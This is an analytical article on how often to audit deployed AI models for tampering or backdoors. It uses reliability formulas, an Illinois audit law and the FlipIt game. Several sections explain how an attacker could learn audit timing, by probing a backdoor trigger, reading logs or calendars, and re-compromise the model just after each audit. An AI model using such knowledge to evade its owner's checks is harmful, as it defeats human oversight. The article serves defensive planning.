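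In the 1970s, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplified the problem by treating inspections as a continuous rate, such as a number per month, instead of a list of dates. Kaio and Osaki extended this approach to inspections that can miss a failure. If the failure rate is constant and an inspection takes no time, their answer is the square-root formula above. If the failure rate varies, the number of inspections per month should be proportional to its square root. An owner who thinks a compromise is four times as likely in the weeks after a new release would audit twice as often in those weeks under this rule.

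The exact solution differs slightly from the square-root formula. Kaio and Osaki worked out a case with a failure rate of 0.02, an inspection cost of 10, a downtime cost of 4 and a 10% chance that an inspection misses a failure. The best plan was to wait 15.1 units of time before the first inspection and 13.4 between later ones, while the formula gives 14.3 throughout. The first wait is longer because the system certainly works at the start, whereas a later inspection may have missed a failure. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for any pattern of failures, including when tests take time. The extra precision makes very little difference to the total cost. When Kaio and Osaki compared three approximate methods with the exact one, in an example with perfect inspections, the total costs were within half a percent of each other.

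This tolerance matters because nobody knows r for AI models. There are too few confirmed cases, and undetected compromises are never counted. But D* depends only on the square root of r. If the true rate is four times the owner's guess, her interval is twice the optimal length and her daily cost is 25% above the minimum. If she is wrong by a factor of 100, she pays about five times the minimum. Keller also gives a solution for an unknown failure probability that makes the worst case as mild as possible.

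An owner could also time her audits by warning signs. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) models someone who watches a continuous signal and decides when to pay for an inspection that may miss the problem. It claims to be the first mathematical treatment of quickest detection with such inspections. The approach might help detect tampering that slightly degrades a model, but not a dormant backdoor, which gives no signal.

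Blind spots lengthen the best interval between audits, whereas random misses shorten it. More frequent audits don't reduce the exposure to a backdoor that the method can't detect, so r in the formula becomes r(1 − h), where 1 − h is the share of backdoors it can detect. Suppose that a test finds half of all backdoors. If chance decides which half, the firm should audit every 37 days. If the test always finds the same half, the firm should audit every 89 days and spend the savings on a different test. The firm can't tell which case applies from a published sensitivity of 50% alone.

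### Yearly audits required by law

Illinois will soon require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. Advocates had wanted similar audits in the earlier California and New York laws, but neither law ended up including them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

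From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent third party to audit certain developers' compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The audit requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also reads the audit as covering compliance with that section. Morrison Foerster describes the requirement more broadly as safety audits of frontier AI models, which suggests that someone will test the models.

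The framework addresses tampering in one item, which requires the developer to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The Act doesn't define "unreleased", which could cover every model whose weights the developer has not published, including those it serves over the internet, or only models it has not yet launched. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own security practices. The section doesn't require her to compare the deployed weights with a reference or look for hidden behaviour.

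The Act's reporting rules don't fill the gap. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, although harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, so a backdoor that nobody has found doesn't trigger the deadline.

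Even if the auditor did test the model, a year would be a long time between audits. By the exposure formula, a compromise would last 183 days on average with a perfect test, a year and a half with q = 0.5, and four and a half years with q = 0.2. For the example firm, audits and exposure would together cost about $9,400 a day with yearly audits and a perfect test, three times the minimum. Yearly audits would be the cheapest choice only if the firm expected one compromise every 91 years.

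The yearly audit is more useful for confirming that other checks are still running. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to compare the weights in service with a signed reference every hour, and an engineer accidentally switches off the comparisons during an upgrade. An auditor who inspects the records once a year would discover this after six months on average. Until then, an attacker could replace the weights without setting off an alarm.

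## FlipIt: a game of hidden takeover

The formula for the cheapest audit interval assumes that compromises, like machine breakdowns, happen at the same rate however often anyone checks. But an attacker can adapt to the owner's schedule. If the example firm audits every 63 days, an attack at a random moment gives the attacker control for 32 days on average and costs him the equivalent of 10 days of control. He would therefore attack far more often than the firm's expected rate of once in 1,000 days. His best interval between attacks, calculated with the method explained below, is 36 days, which would give him control of the model 72% of the time.

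The firm needs an audit interval that still works after the attacker responds to it. The game FlipIt is a simple model of this problem, and the move costs k0 and k1 come from it.

### Origin in network break-ins

van Dijk and colleagues designed the game with *advanced persistent threats* in mind. These are long, stealthy attacks by well-funded groups, with people directing each step. One of their examples is Stuxnet, the worm that disabled an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Another is the break-in at the security company RSA, whose laboratories employed three of the game's four inventors. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), they proposed FlipIt in response to that attack. The fourth inventor, Ronald Rivest of MIT, presented it at the CRYPTO conference in 2011.

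FlipIt assumes that an attacker will sooner or later take over completely and may do so again after every clean-up, whereas cryptographers usually assume that secret keys stay secret. The defender can't prevent these takeovers, but she can decide how often to take control back.

### The rules

Two players, a defender and an attacker, compete for control of one resource, such as a computer or a password. Van Dijk and colleagues explain the rules with buttons. Each player has a button and a light that the other can't see. Either player can press at any time, and each press costs a fixed amount and always gives that player control. The player's light flashes if the press took control from the opponent; otherwise, the press was wasted. The defender starts in control, and the game goes on indefinitely.

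A player can find out who is in control only by pressing the button, which lowers that player's score. If an attacker took over yesterday, the defender doesn't know that she lost the resource, and the attacker doesn't know whether he still has it.

Each player's score, the *benefit*, is a long-run average:

benefit = share of time in control − move cost × moves per day.

In symbols, the benefit is βᵢ = γᵢ − kᵢαᵢ, where γ is the share of time in control, k is the move cost in days and α is the number of moves per day. The subscript i is 0 for the defender and 1 for the attacker. A benefit of 1 means permanent control at no cost. The diagram shows 100 days of play between the example firm, whose move cost is 2 days, and an attacker whose move cost is 10 days.

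```
day  0         20        40        60        80        100
     A---------A----X====A---------A---------A---------A

     A  audit      X  attack      ====  attacker in control
```

After the audit on day 0, the firm audits five more times, which costs it the equivalent of 10 days of control. It has control for 90 days, so its benefit is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. The attacker has control for 10 days, and his one attack costs the equivalent of 10 days, so his benefit is zero.

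The two shares of control always add up to 1, but each move reduces the benefit of the player who makes it, so the total benefit falls as the players move more. Two players who move often can both end up worse off than two who move rarely.

### Applying the game to an AI model

van Dijk and colleagues do not discuss AI models, so the right-hand column of the table is an interpretation of their game and not part of it.

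| In the game | For an AI model |
|---|---|
| Resource | The model in service |
| Defender | The model's owner |
| Attacker | Someone who tampers with the model |
| Defender's move | An audit with restoration |
| Attacker's move | A successful compromise |
| Control | Whether the model in service is free of the attacker's change |
| Light | The result of the audit |
| k0 | Cost of an audit with restoration, divided by the owner's loss per day of compromise |
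| k1 | Cost of a compromise, including failed attempts, divided by the attacker's gain per day |

Two of the uses suggested in the FlipIt paper come close to auditing a model. The first is refreshing virtual machines, the simulated computers that data centres run in large numbers. The operator regularly replaces each one with a clean copy, which removes any intruder, even one nobody has noticed. An AI company could likewise reload its signed weights and serving software every night, without first checking whether the running copies had changed. This would remove any change made since the signing, but the company wouldn't learn that there had been one.

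The other use is cloud auditing, where a customer checks whether a provider still delivers the service it promised, such as storing a file on fast disks. The provider is the attacker, and its move is to secretly downgrade the service. The customer's check forces it to comply again. A customer who checks whether a rented model has been swapped for another is in a similar position, except that the provider may ignore her complaint. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) also treats the model's owner as the adversary, in a game where the owner hides weight updates from an independent validator.

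FlipIt best fits attacks on stored weights and serving software, because someone with access can attack at any time. It fits poisoned training data less well, partly because the attacker can't choose when to attack. The defender in FlipIt also starts in control, whereas a model trained on poisoned data may already contain the backdoor when it enters service. The basic game assumes that every move succeeds, so the owner's audits never miss tampering and restoration never fails.

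### Fixed intervals on both sides

In the simplest version, each player follows a periodic schedule, moving at regular intervals from a random starting point, and neither uses feedback about the other's moves. Suppose the owner audits α0 times a day and the attacker attacks α1 times a day. Her interval is 1/α0 days and his is 1/α1 days.

If he moves no more often than she does, his share of control follows in three steps:

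1. The probability that an attack falls between two given audits is her interval divided by his, or α1/α0.
2. An attack that does fall there is equally likely to come at any moment, so on average he holds the model for half of her interval.
3. His share of the time is therefore α1/(2α0).

After subtracting the costs, the benefits are

β0 = 1 − α1/(2α0) − k0α0 for the owner, and

β1 = α1/(2α0) − k1α1 for the attacker.

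If he moves more often than she does, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. An audit falls between two attacks, and the owner keeps the model for half of his interval on average:

β0 = α0/(2α1) − k0α0 and β1 = 1 − α0/(2α1) − k1α1.

With audits every 20 days and attacks every 100 days, the first pair of formulas applies, and the attacker is in control 20/200, or 10%, of the time.

This figure is an average over the random starting points, and a single game can turn out differently. Since 100 is a multiple of 20, every attack comes the same number of days after an audit. The attacker has control 19% of the time if that gap is one day, but only 1% if it is 19 days. Van Dijk and colleagues solve this by having a player choose a new random starting point after certain moves (the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on), which brings the long-run result of any single game to the average. An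 owner who audits at fixed intervals could also shift her audit dates occasionally, so that unlucky timing doesn't last for years.

### The equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, here a pair of rates, where neither player can gain by changing only their own. To find it, we need each player's best response to the other's rate.

When the attacker is the slower player, his benefit can be written as

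β1 = α1 × (1/(2α0) − k1).

The bracket is the attacker's average profit per attack, which is the number of days he holds the model minus the attack's cost in days. If the owner's audit interval is longer than 2k1, attacks are profitable and he should attack more often, but if it is shorter, they lose and he should stay out. At exactly 2k1, he breaks even at any attack rate up to the owner's audit rate.

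For a given attack rate, the owner's benefit is highest when

α0 = √(α1/(2k0)).

This is the same square-root formula as for breakdowns, with a perfect test and with the attack rate replacing the failure rate. In FlipIt, however, the attack rate depends on the audits.

If audits are cheaper than attacks, so that k0 is less than k1, both players are content only at

α0 = 1/(2k1) and α1 = k0/(2k1²).

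The first is the audit rate at which attacks break even, and the second is the attack rate at which the owner has no reason to audit more or less often. For the example firm, with k0 = 2 and k1 = 10, these are one audit every 20 days and one attack every 100 days, as in the diagram. The attacker has control 10% of the time and audits cost another 10%, so the firm's benefit is 0.8. The firm spends $5,000 a day on audits and loses $5,000 a day to attacks.

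The owner's equilibrium rate depends on the attacker's cost, not her own. If a new tool halved the audit cost k0 from 2 days to 1, the firm would still audit every 20 days, but attacks would come every 200 days instead of every 100. If the attack rate stayed the same, the firm would audit more often, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. The attack rate therefore has to fall until 20 days is again the firm's best audit interval.

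The table shows the equilibrium for three attackers whose costs differ, with the firm's k0 fixed at 2 days.

| Attacker's move cost (k1) | Audits every | Attacks every | Attacker in control | Firm's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 100 days | 10% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 days | 4 days | 4 days | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 8 days | 4 days | 75% | 0 | 0.5 |

When the costs are equal, both players move at rate 1/(2k0), and each has control half the time. When audits cost more than attacks, the formulas from the first case swap, giving α0 = k1/(2k0²) and α1 = 1/(2k0). The side with the higher move cost always gets zero benefit. In the last row, the firm still has control a quarter of the time, but its audits cost as much as that control is worth.

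A weakness of the first equilibrium is that the attacker has no incentive to choose a move every 100 days, since he earns nothing whether he does that, attacks every 30 days, or stays out. The pair of rates would last if the players reached it, but van Dijk and colleagues don't explain how players who can't see each other's moves would get there. They also assume that each player knows the other's move cost. Later researchers have let players learn by trial and error. For example, *PoolFlip* (2025) offers a software environment in which attackers and defenders can learn to play an extended version of the game through reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.

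### Why equal intervals work best without feedback

Instead of using equal intervals, the owner could draw the length of each one independently from the same distribution. This is called a *renewal schedule*, and the exponential schedule is one example. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if neither player gets feedback during the game, a periodic schedule with a random start gives her a higher benefit than any other renewal schedule with the same average rate. This holds whichever periodic or renewal schedule the attacker uses. The same is true for the attacker, so two rational players choosing among these schedules will both choose periodic ones.

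Uneven intervals are worse because an attack is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Suppose the owner flips a coin after each audit to decide whether to wait 10 or 30 days. She still audits every 20 days on average, but the 30-day gaps make up three quarters of the time. An attack at a random moment therefore has a 75% chance of falling in a long gap, where it lasts 15 days on average, and a 25% chance of falling in a short one, where it lasts 5. Overall, an attack lasts 12.5 days on average, compared with 10 for equal intervals.

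The general proof follows the same idea. Let g(y) be the probability density of the time y since the owner's last audit, and S(y) the probability that the attacker hasn't moved in the last y days. The owner is in control if her last move is more recent than his, so

her share of control = ∫ g(y) S(y) dy.

Because S(y) falls as y grows, she wants as much of g as possible at small values of y. But g(y) = α0(1 − F(y)), where F(y) is the probability that an interval is no longer than y, so g can never exceed her audit rate, α0. A periodic schedule keeps g at this maximum for every y up to 1/α0 and at zero from there on, so no other schedule with the same rate can put more of g at small values of y.

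Randomizing the audit schedule can leave the firm worse off. If the firm kept its average of one audit every 20 days but switched to an exponential schedule, an attacker who strikes every 100 days would have control 19.9% of the time instead of 10%. The firm's benefit would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 at the same audit cost.

The proof doesn't cover schedules in which one interval depends on another, which van Dijk and colleagues leave as an open problem. It also doesn't apply if the attacker can learn the dates of past audits, because he could then predict the next one when the intervals are equal.

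### Keeping the attacker out

The owner can do better than the equilibrium if she audits a little more often. At any rate above 1/(2k1), the average attack yields less than it costs, and a rational attacker without feedback stays out altogether. This is *deterrence*. If the example firm audits every 19 days, an attack gives control for 9.5 days on average and costs 10. With no attacks, the firm pays only for its audits, and its benefit is 1 − 2/19, or 0.895. As the interval gets closer to 20 days from below, the benefit approaches

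1 − k0/(2k1) = 0.9.

At the equilibrium, audits and attacks together cost the firm $10,000 a day. With audits every 19 days and no attacks, it pays about $5,300 a day, which saves $1.7 million a year.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues worked through a similar case with cryptographic keys in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. A company has 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. Replacing a key costs $1, and a stolen key costs the company $200 a year until someone replaces it. An attacker pays $10,000 to steal all the keys at once and can earn $4 a year from each, or $40,000 in total. His move cost is therefore a quarter of a year, the time he needs to earn back the $10,000. If the company replaces every key slightly more often than twice a year, an attacker without feedback can't make a profit. The replacements cost about $2 per key per year, 1% of the $200 the company would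 lose if the key stayed stolen.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker earns $4 a year from each key. If he could earn $40, his move cost would be a tenth as large relative to his earnings, and the company would have to replace the keys every 18 days, at $20 per key per year. The firm with the AI model also has to guess how much control of the model is worth to an unknown attacker.

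### Why announcing a rate can help

Auditing every 19 days while nobody attacks is not an equilibrium of the original game. If the owner knew that nobody was attacking, her best response would be to stop auditing. A rational attacker would expect this and resume attacking. In equilibrium, attacks must be frequent enough to make her audits worthwhile.

An announcement can avoid this if the owner can't go back on it. Van Dijk and colleagues analyse a version in which the attacker learns her audit rate before the game starts and then chooses his own best rate. She picks her rate knowing that he will do this. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits and the other responds. She only has to compare the rates she could announce, each with the response it would provoke, and no longer has to check whether 19 days is the best response to his attack rate.

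She compares two options. She can announce a rate slightly above 1/(2k1) and keep him out, which gives her almost 1 − k0/(2k1). Or she can audit rarely and accept many attacks. The best rate for that is k1/(8k0²), with a benefit of k1/(8k0). Deterrence is the better choice if

k1 > (4 − √12) × k0, or about 0.54 × k0.

Announcing a rate can therefore benefit the defender even when an audit costs more than an attack. The table compares the results with those at equilibrium, again with k0 = 2.

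| Attacker's move cost (k1) | Firm's benefit at the equilibrium | Best rate to announce | Firm's benefit after announcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.8 | Slightly more than one audit every 20 days | Almost 0.9 |
| 2 days | 0 | Slightly more than one audit every 4 days | Almost 0.5 |
| 1 day | 0 | One audit every 32 days | 0.06 |

Commitment helps most when the two sides' costs are equal. The firm then keeps almost half the value of its model, whereas without commitment both sides move so often that their costs use up everything they gain. In the last row, the firm would have to audit more than once every two days to deter the attacker. That would cost more than the model is worth to the firm, so it is better off accepting that the attacker will have control most of the time.

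The attacker has to believe the announcement. Once he stays out, every audit comes back clean, and the owner is tempted to save $100,000 by skipping one. A contract with an outside auditor that is expensive to break would make skipping less tempting. Under the Illinois law, a large developer that wrote an audit interval into its published safety framework would also have a legal reason to keep to it. The announcement should give the audit rate but not the dates.

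*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies the same order of moves to AI systems. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before an attack and on repairs afterwards. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for a way in. The paper derives the cheapest combination of spending that deters the attacker, and conditions under which the defender does best to fund only one activity or neither. The model covers how much to spend, not when to audit, but in both models a defender may be able to deter an attacker and still find it too expensive.

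The FlipIt paper by van Dijk and colleagues seems to be wrong that an exponential schedule beats a periodic one when k1 is less than twice k0 and the attacker knows everything about the owner's schedule except the actual dates. By the paper's own theorem on announced rates, a periodic schedule gives the owner a benefit of almost 0.5 when the two costs are equal, but its table gives the best exponential schedule only 0.126. The claim therefore gives an owner whose audit dates stay secret no reason to switch to an exponential schedule.

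### The danger of auditing slightly too rarely

When compromises are random, a wrong guess about the failure rate reduces an owner's benefit only slightly, but when the owner is trying to deter an attacker, a wrong guess about k1 can reduce it much more. Suppose that the firm audits every 19 days because it believes that k1 is 10, when it is really 9. The average attack then lasts half a day longer than the attacker needs to break even. Since each attack makes a small profit, his best response is to attack about every 18.5 days. He then has control 51% of the time, and the firm's benefit drops from 0.895 to 0.38.

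A real attacker may not react so sharply. His benefit is only 0.03, which may not be worth the trouble, and breaking into the same company every 18 days may be impossible. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest variants in which a player has a limited budget or has to wait after each move. Either would reduce the effect of a small mistake.

Still, auditing too rarely is a much more expensive mistake than auditing too often. Auditing every 15 days instead of every 19 costs the firm an extra $1,400 a day, and it deters any attacker without feedback whose move cost is above 7.5 days. This margin is useful because the attacker's cost can fall without the firm's knowledge. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends FlipIt to include a corrupt insider who sells information to the attacker. For example, a password bought from an employee could suddenly make the attacker's move cost much lower.

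### Why relative cost matters most

At the equilibrium with k0 below k1, the owner's benefit is 1 − k0/k1. If the owner instead audits just often enough to deter the attacker, the benefit approaches 1 − k0/(2k1). Both values depend only on the ratio of the two costs, so if both costs doubled, the owner would audit half as often and get the same benefit.

The ratio uses costs measured in days of control, so it can differ greatly from the ratio of costs in dollars. In the example with the cryptographic keys, replacing all 10,000 keys costs $10,000, the same as stealing them. But the company's move cost in days is only a fiftieth of the attacker's, because a key is worth $200 a year to the company and $4 to the attacker. A thief who can earn little from a model is easy to deter even if breaking in is cheap. An intelligence service that values each day of control at $1 million and can get in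 for $1 million has a k1 of 1 day, and the example firm can't afford to keep it out.

Bowers and colleagues recommend lowering the defender's move cost and raising the attacker's. The defender can make her own moves cheaper by, for instance, using virtual machines that take a couple of minutes to restore. For AI models, the equivalent would be the nightly reload of signed weights. If a reload cost the firm $500, k0 would be 0.01 days, and a daily reload would deter attackers whose k1 is at least half a day, leaving the firm with a benefit of 0.99. This applies only to attacks that a reload can undo. Backdoors in the signed weights still require the $100,000 audit, so the firm faces two separate games with very different cost ratios.

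The defender can also make attacks harder. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting a secret across several servers, so an attacker has to break into all of them. An AI company could similarly require two people to sign each new checkpoint with separate keys. If this doubled k1 to 20 days, the company could deter the attacker by auditing at intervals just under 40 days, and its benefit would approach 0.95.

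Detection can raise k1 too. The attacker in FlipIt loses only control when an audit finds him, but the intruder Laws and colleagues describe also tries to limit his risk of detection. Discovery may lose him an informant or a secret way in. If that loss is worth 5 days of control to him, k1 rises from 10 days to 15, because a perfect audit always finds him eventually. Auditing slightly more often than every 30 days would then deter him. An owner who investigates how the attacker got in, and closes that route, therefore deters attackers more with each audit than one who only restores the model.

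The owner's k0 depends on whose losses she counts. Suppose that each day of compromise costs the firm's customers another $450,000. If the firm counts only its own loss of $50,000 a day, its k0 is 2 days and it gives up on deterring the intelligence service. If it includes its customers' losses, k0 falls to 0.2 days. Audits slightly more often than every two days would then be worth their $50,000 a day, because they prevent $500,000 a day in harm. The firm won't pay for them to prevent its own losses alone, so someone else would have to require or subsidise them.

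## What each side learns from an audit, and why timing should be unpredictable

Audits every 19 days deter the attacker with a move cost of 10 days only if he doesn't know when they happen. If he can find out, he attacks right after an audit, controls the model for 19 days at a move cost of 10 days, and attacks again after the next audit. The owner can also learn from the attacker's moves, for instance by using her logs to work out when a compromise began.

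### Feedback and prior knowledge

Van Dijk and colleagues define several versions of FlipIt that differ in what a player knows about the opponent. *Feedback* is what the player learns with each move, and prior knowledge is what the player knows before the game starts.

| Type of knowledge | When the player gets it | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | Nothing about the opponent's moves |
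| Last move | With each of his own moves | The exact time of the opponent's latest move |
| Full history | With each of his own moves | The times of all moves so far |
| Rate of play | Before the game | How often the opponent moves on average |
| Knowledge of strategy | Before the game | How the opponent chooses her intervals, but not the results of any random draws |

An *adaptive attacker* has last-move or full-history feedback and uses it to time his next attack. If the owner draws each interval between audits independently, the full history helps the attacker no more than the last move does, because older audits don't improve his prediction of the next one. He also doesn't need prior knowledge of the owner's audit rate or strategy, since he can estimate both from the audit times he observes.

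In the basic game, an attacker has to attack to get this information, but some real attackers can get it with almost no effort. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a thief who tests a stolen password by trying to log in. When the account's owner changes the password, she doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen the old one.

### How an attacker could notice an audit

If a firm serves its model to the public, an attacker can test his backdoor, as he might test a stolen password, by sending a request that contains the trigger. A normal answer suggests that someone has restored the model since his last test. If he tests it every Monday, he can tell which week that happened.

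An attacker with access to the firm's servers may learn much more. Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, a study of learning in the game, point out that an intruder may be able to learn from an organisation's detailed logs when the organisation last refreshed a machine. With a model, he might check when the server last loaded the weights, or notice a batch of requests that look more like test questions than customers' work. He could also learn the audit date without touching the model, for example from an employee's calendar.

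Bowers and colleagues advise defenders to limit what attackers can learn, and suggest leaving the time of a clean-up out of the system's logs. They also propose making audit requests look like normal ones and spreading them thinly through ordinary traffic. They had cloud storage in mind, where the provider being audited sees every request and so has complete feedback about the customer's audits.

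The owner can also make it risky for an attacker to test whether he still has control. Bowers and colleagues note that if the system logs failed logins, every attempt to use an old password may lead to an investigation. A request containing a backdoor's trigger looks less suspicious than a failed login, but an owner who keeps her customers' requests can search them once she knows the trigger. An attacker who tests his backdoor every day leaves 365 copies of the trigger in those records each year.

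### What the logs can tell the owner

Bowers and colleagues also advise monitoring the system closely, so that the defender learns more about the attacker. The owner can do this and still leave clean-up times out of the serving system's logs by keeping detailed records on a separate machine that an intruder in the serving system can't read or alter.

How precisely the auditor can date a compromise depends on its type. If someone replaced the weights and the firm compares fingerprints every hour, the records narrow the time to within an hour. If the backdoor came from poisoned training data, she can test the saved checkpoints to find the first one that contains it. She starts in the middle and halves the range with each test, so 200 checkpoints take at most eight tests. This works only if the backdoor stayed in the model once it appeared and her test can detect it. Stored requests may also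 show when the attacker first used the trigger, which can be long after planting it.

The dates when attacks began can reveal whether the attacker knows the audit schedule. With audits every 20 days, an attack that starts at a random time has a 10% chance of starting within two days after an audit. The chance that three separate attacks at random times would all start that soon after an audit is only 1 in 1,000. If the owner sees this pattern, she should assume that someone can see her audits.

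Knowing the attacker's timing also helps the defender choose her own. If he strikes at regular intervals and she learns the date of one attack, she can restore the model right after each later one. If his intervals are exponentially distributed, Bowers and colleagues report that her best reply is a periodic schedule, because his past attacks don't help her predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues conjecture that a defender facing an adaptive attacker can always do better with feedback than without it.

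### Why a fixed calendar fails

Suppose the example firm audits every 20 days and the attacker has last-move feedback. The random starting date protects the firm only until his first attack. If he then learns that the last audit was six days ago, he knows the next one is in 14 days, and every later date too.

From then on he strikes immediately after each audit and is in control practically all the time. With intervals of δ0 days between audits, the benefits are

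β0 = −k0/δ0 for the owner, and

β1 = 1 − k1/δ0 for the attacker.

With k0 = 2, k1 = 10 and δ0 = 20, the firm's benefit is −0.1 and the attacker's is 0.5. The firm loses $50,000 a day to the attacker and would be better off not auditing, because the audits cost another $5,000 a day and restore the model for only a moment.

A fixed calendar can still deter the attacker if the audits are frequent enough. Each attack now gives him a whole interval of control instead of half of one, so the interval has to be shorter than k1 rather than 2k1. The firm would have to audit slightly more often than every 10 days, for a benefit of almost 1 − k0/k1 = 0.8. Against an attacker without feedback, it could audit half as often and get almost 0.9. The attacker's feedback therefore costs the firm about $5,000 a day, even if he never attacks.

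The same factor of two appears in Bowers and colleagues' example of a company with 10,000 cryptographic keys. If the thief can tell when a key has changed, the company has to replace keys about every three months instead of every six, and the yearly cost per key rises from $2 to $4.

### Audits at random intervals

If the owner uses an exponential schedule, past audit dates don't help anyone predict the next one. At an average rate of λ audits per day, the chance of an audit in the next day is always about λ, however long ago the last one was. With a mean interval of 20 days, that chance is about 5%. Under a fixed 20-day calendar, it is zero for most of the interval and then 100%. To approximate the exponential schedule, the owner could have a computer draw a random number each morning and order an audit with a probability of one in 20.

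Van Dijk and colleagues prove that an adaptive attacker's best response to such a schedule is to attack at regular intervals or not to attack at all. The attacker still receives feedback, but it no longer affects what he should do.

To see what he gains, suppose he attacks every δ days. The probability that no audit has happened x days after an attack is e^(−λx). Adding this up over the δ days until his next attack gives him (1 − e^(−λδ))/λ days of control on average. With z = λδ, the benefits are

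β1 = (1 − e^(−z))/z − k1/δ for the attacker, and

β0 = 1 − (1 − e^(−z))/z − λk0 for the owner.

If he attacks too often, he pays for attacks while he is still in control. If he attacks too rarely, he leaves the model in the owner's hands for long stretches. His benefit is highest when

(1 + z)e^(−z) = 1 − λk1,

and his best interval is δ = z/λ. At this point his benefit is simply e^(−z).

If the firm audits every 20 days on average, λ is 0.05 and λk1 is 0.5, so z is about 1.68. The attacker strikes every 34 days, is in control 48% of the time and gets a benefit of 0.187. The firm's benefit is 1 − 0.485 − 0.1, or about 0.415. Under the fixed calendar, it spent the same amount on audits and its benefit was −0.1, so it is now better off by about $26,000 a day.

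The attacker's best interval grows as the firm audits more often. When λ reaches 1/k1, an average of one audit every 10 days, the right-hand side of the equation is zero and no finite z solves it. Even if he attacked once and never returned, he would have control for only 10 days on average, which equals the cost of the attack. He therefore stays out, and the firm's benefit is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

A fixed calendar with audits slightly less than 10 days apart gives almost the same result, so an owner who knows k1 and can audit often enough to deter the attacker gains nothing from random dates. Random dates help when her estimate of k1 is wrong. Suppose k1 is actually 9 days. The attacker then strikes after every audit on the fixed calendar, and the firm's benefit falls to about −0.2. If the firm uses the exponential schedule instead, his best response is to attack every 39 days, which puts him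 in control a quarter of the time and leaves the firm with a benefit of 0.55.

Random dates also help an owner for whom deterrence isn't worthwhile. If both move costs are 2 days, no fixed calendar gives the owner a positive benefit against an adaptive attacker. The formulas of van Dijk and colleagues give a best exponential schedule with a mean interval of 15.5 days. The attacker then strikes every 9.6 days and is in control three quarters of the time, but the owner still gets a benefit of 0.126. They find that an owner using an exponential schedule does better to deter the attacker if k0 is less than 0.854 times k1, and otherwise does better to audit less often and accept some attacks.

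### Passwords as an example

Bowers and colleagues applied these results to the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days. They assumed that a reset costs $17 and that an email account is worth $2 a day to either side, so k0 is 8.5 days. A stolen password sold for $4 to $30 on criminal markets, so k1 is between 2 and 15 days. An attacker who knows the 90-day rule takes the account back after each reset, and the company's benefit is −0.09.

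With exponential resets, the best mean interval depends strongly on the attacker's cost:

| Price of a stolen password | Mean time between resets | Time between attacks | Company's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | 35 days | $0.06 |
| $18 | 66 days | 42 days | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | No attacks | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | No attacks | $0.87 |

Between $18 and $20, the company switches from tolerating attacks to preventing them, and resets passwords more than six times as often. The values are illustrative, and the $2 a day is a guess. But because of this jump, two reasonable estimates of the attacker's cost could lead to very different advice for an owner near the threshold, although her benefit would be almost the same either way.

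### When the attacker can check without attacking

The calculation for exponential schedules assumes that the attacker learns of an audit only when he attacks. If he can test his backdoor without attacking again, he waits until it stops working and then attacks. He no longer needs to predict the audits, so random intervals don't stop him.

If he tests it constantly, he regains control immediately after each restoration and holds the model until the next one. Only the average interval matters then, so the firm does as badly with exponential audits as with a fixed calendar:

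| The firm's schedule | Benefit if he learns only by attacking | Benefit if he can check constantly for free |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 days | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Exponential, mean of 20 days | 0.415 | −0.1 |
| Slightly more often than every 10 days | Almost 0.8 | Almost 0.8 |
| Exponential, mean slightly below 10 days | Almost 0.8 | Almost 0.8 |

The attacker does nearly as well by checking once a week. If the intervals between audits are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 days, he would be without the model for an average of 3.7 days after a restoration and in control 84% of the time. The firm's benefit would be 0.06.

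An owner who can't prevent this has to audit often enough to deter the attacker or make it harder for him to check the model, for example by hiding that she has restored it. Van Dijk and colleagues note that defenders often conceal that they have discovered an intruder, so that he doesn't change his methods. An owner who has found the trigger could send requests containing it to an isolated copy of the compromised model. The attacker would see his backdoor working and have no reason to return. She can't do this if she restored the model from a clean copy without learning the trigger.

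Unpredictable timing also does little against poisoned training data, which reach customers with a release, so the owner should still audit on release days.

### A minimum wait between audits

Exponential schedules waste some audits. With a mean interval of 8 days, 22% of audits come within two days of the last one, when a new attacker would have had little time to benefit. In a *delayed-exponential* schedule, the owner waits a fixed time Δ after each audit, then an additional, exponentially distributed time before the next.

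If an adaptive attacker attacks and learns that the last audit was less than Δ days ago, he knows he is safe until the minimum wait is over. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that his best plan is to wait until this safe period ends, then wait a further fixed time before attacking again. If the safe period is already over when he attacks, he waits only the fixed time.

They had no formula for the benefits, so they simulated the game, with 10 runs of 100,000 time steps for each pair of strategies. They tried minimum waits of up to 50 steps with many audit rates, and searched for the attacker's best reply to each combination.

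| Attacker's move cost divided by owner's | Owner's benefit, exponential | Owner's benefit, delayed exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.156 |
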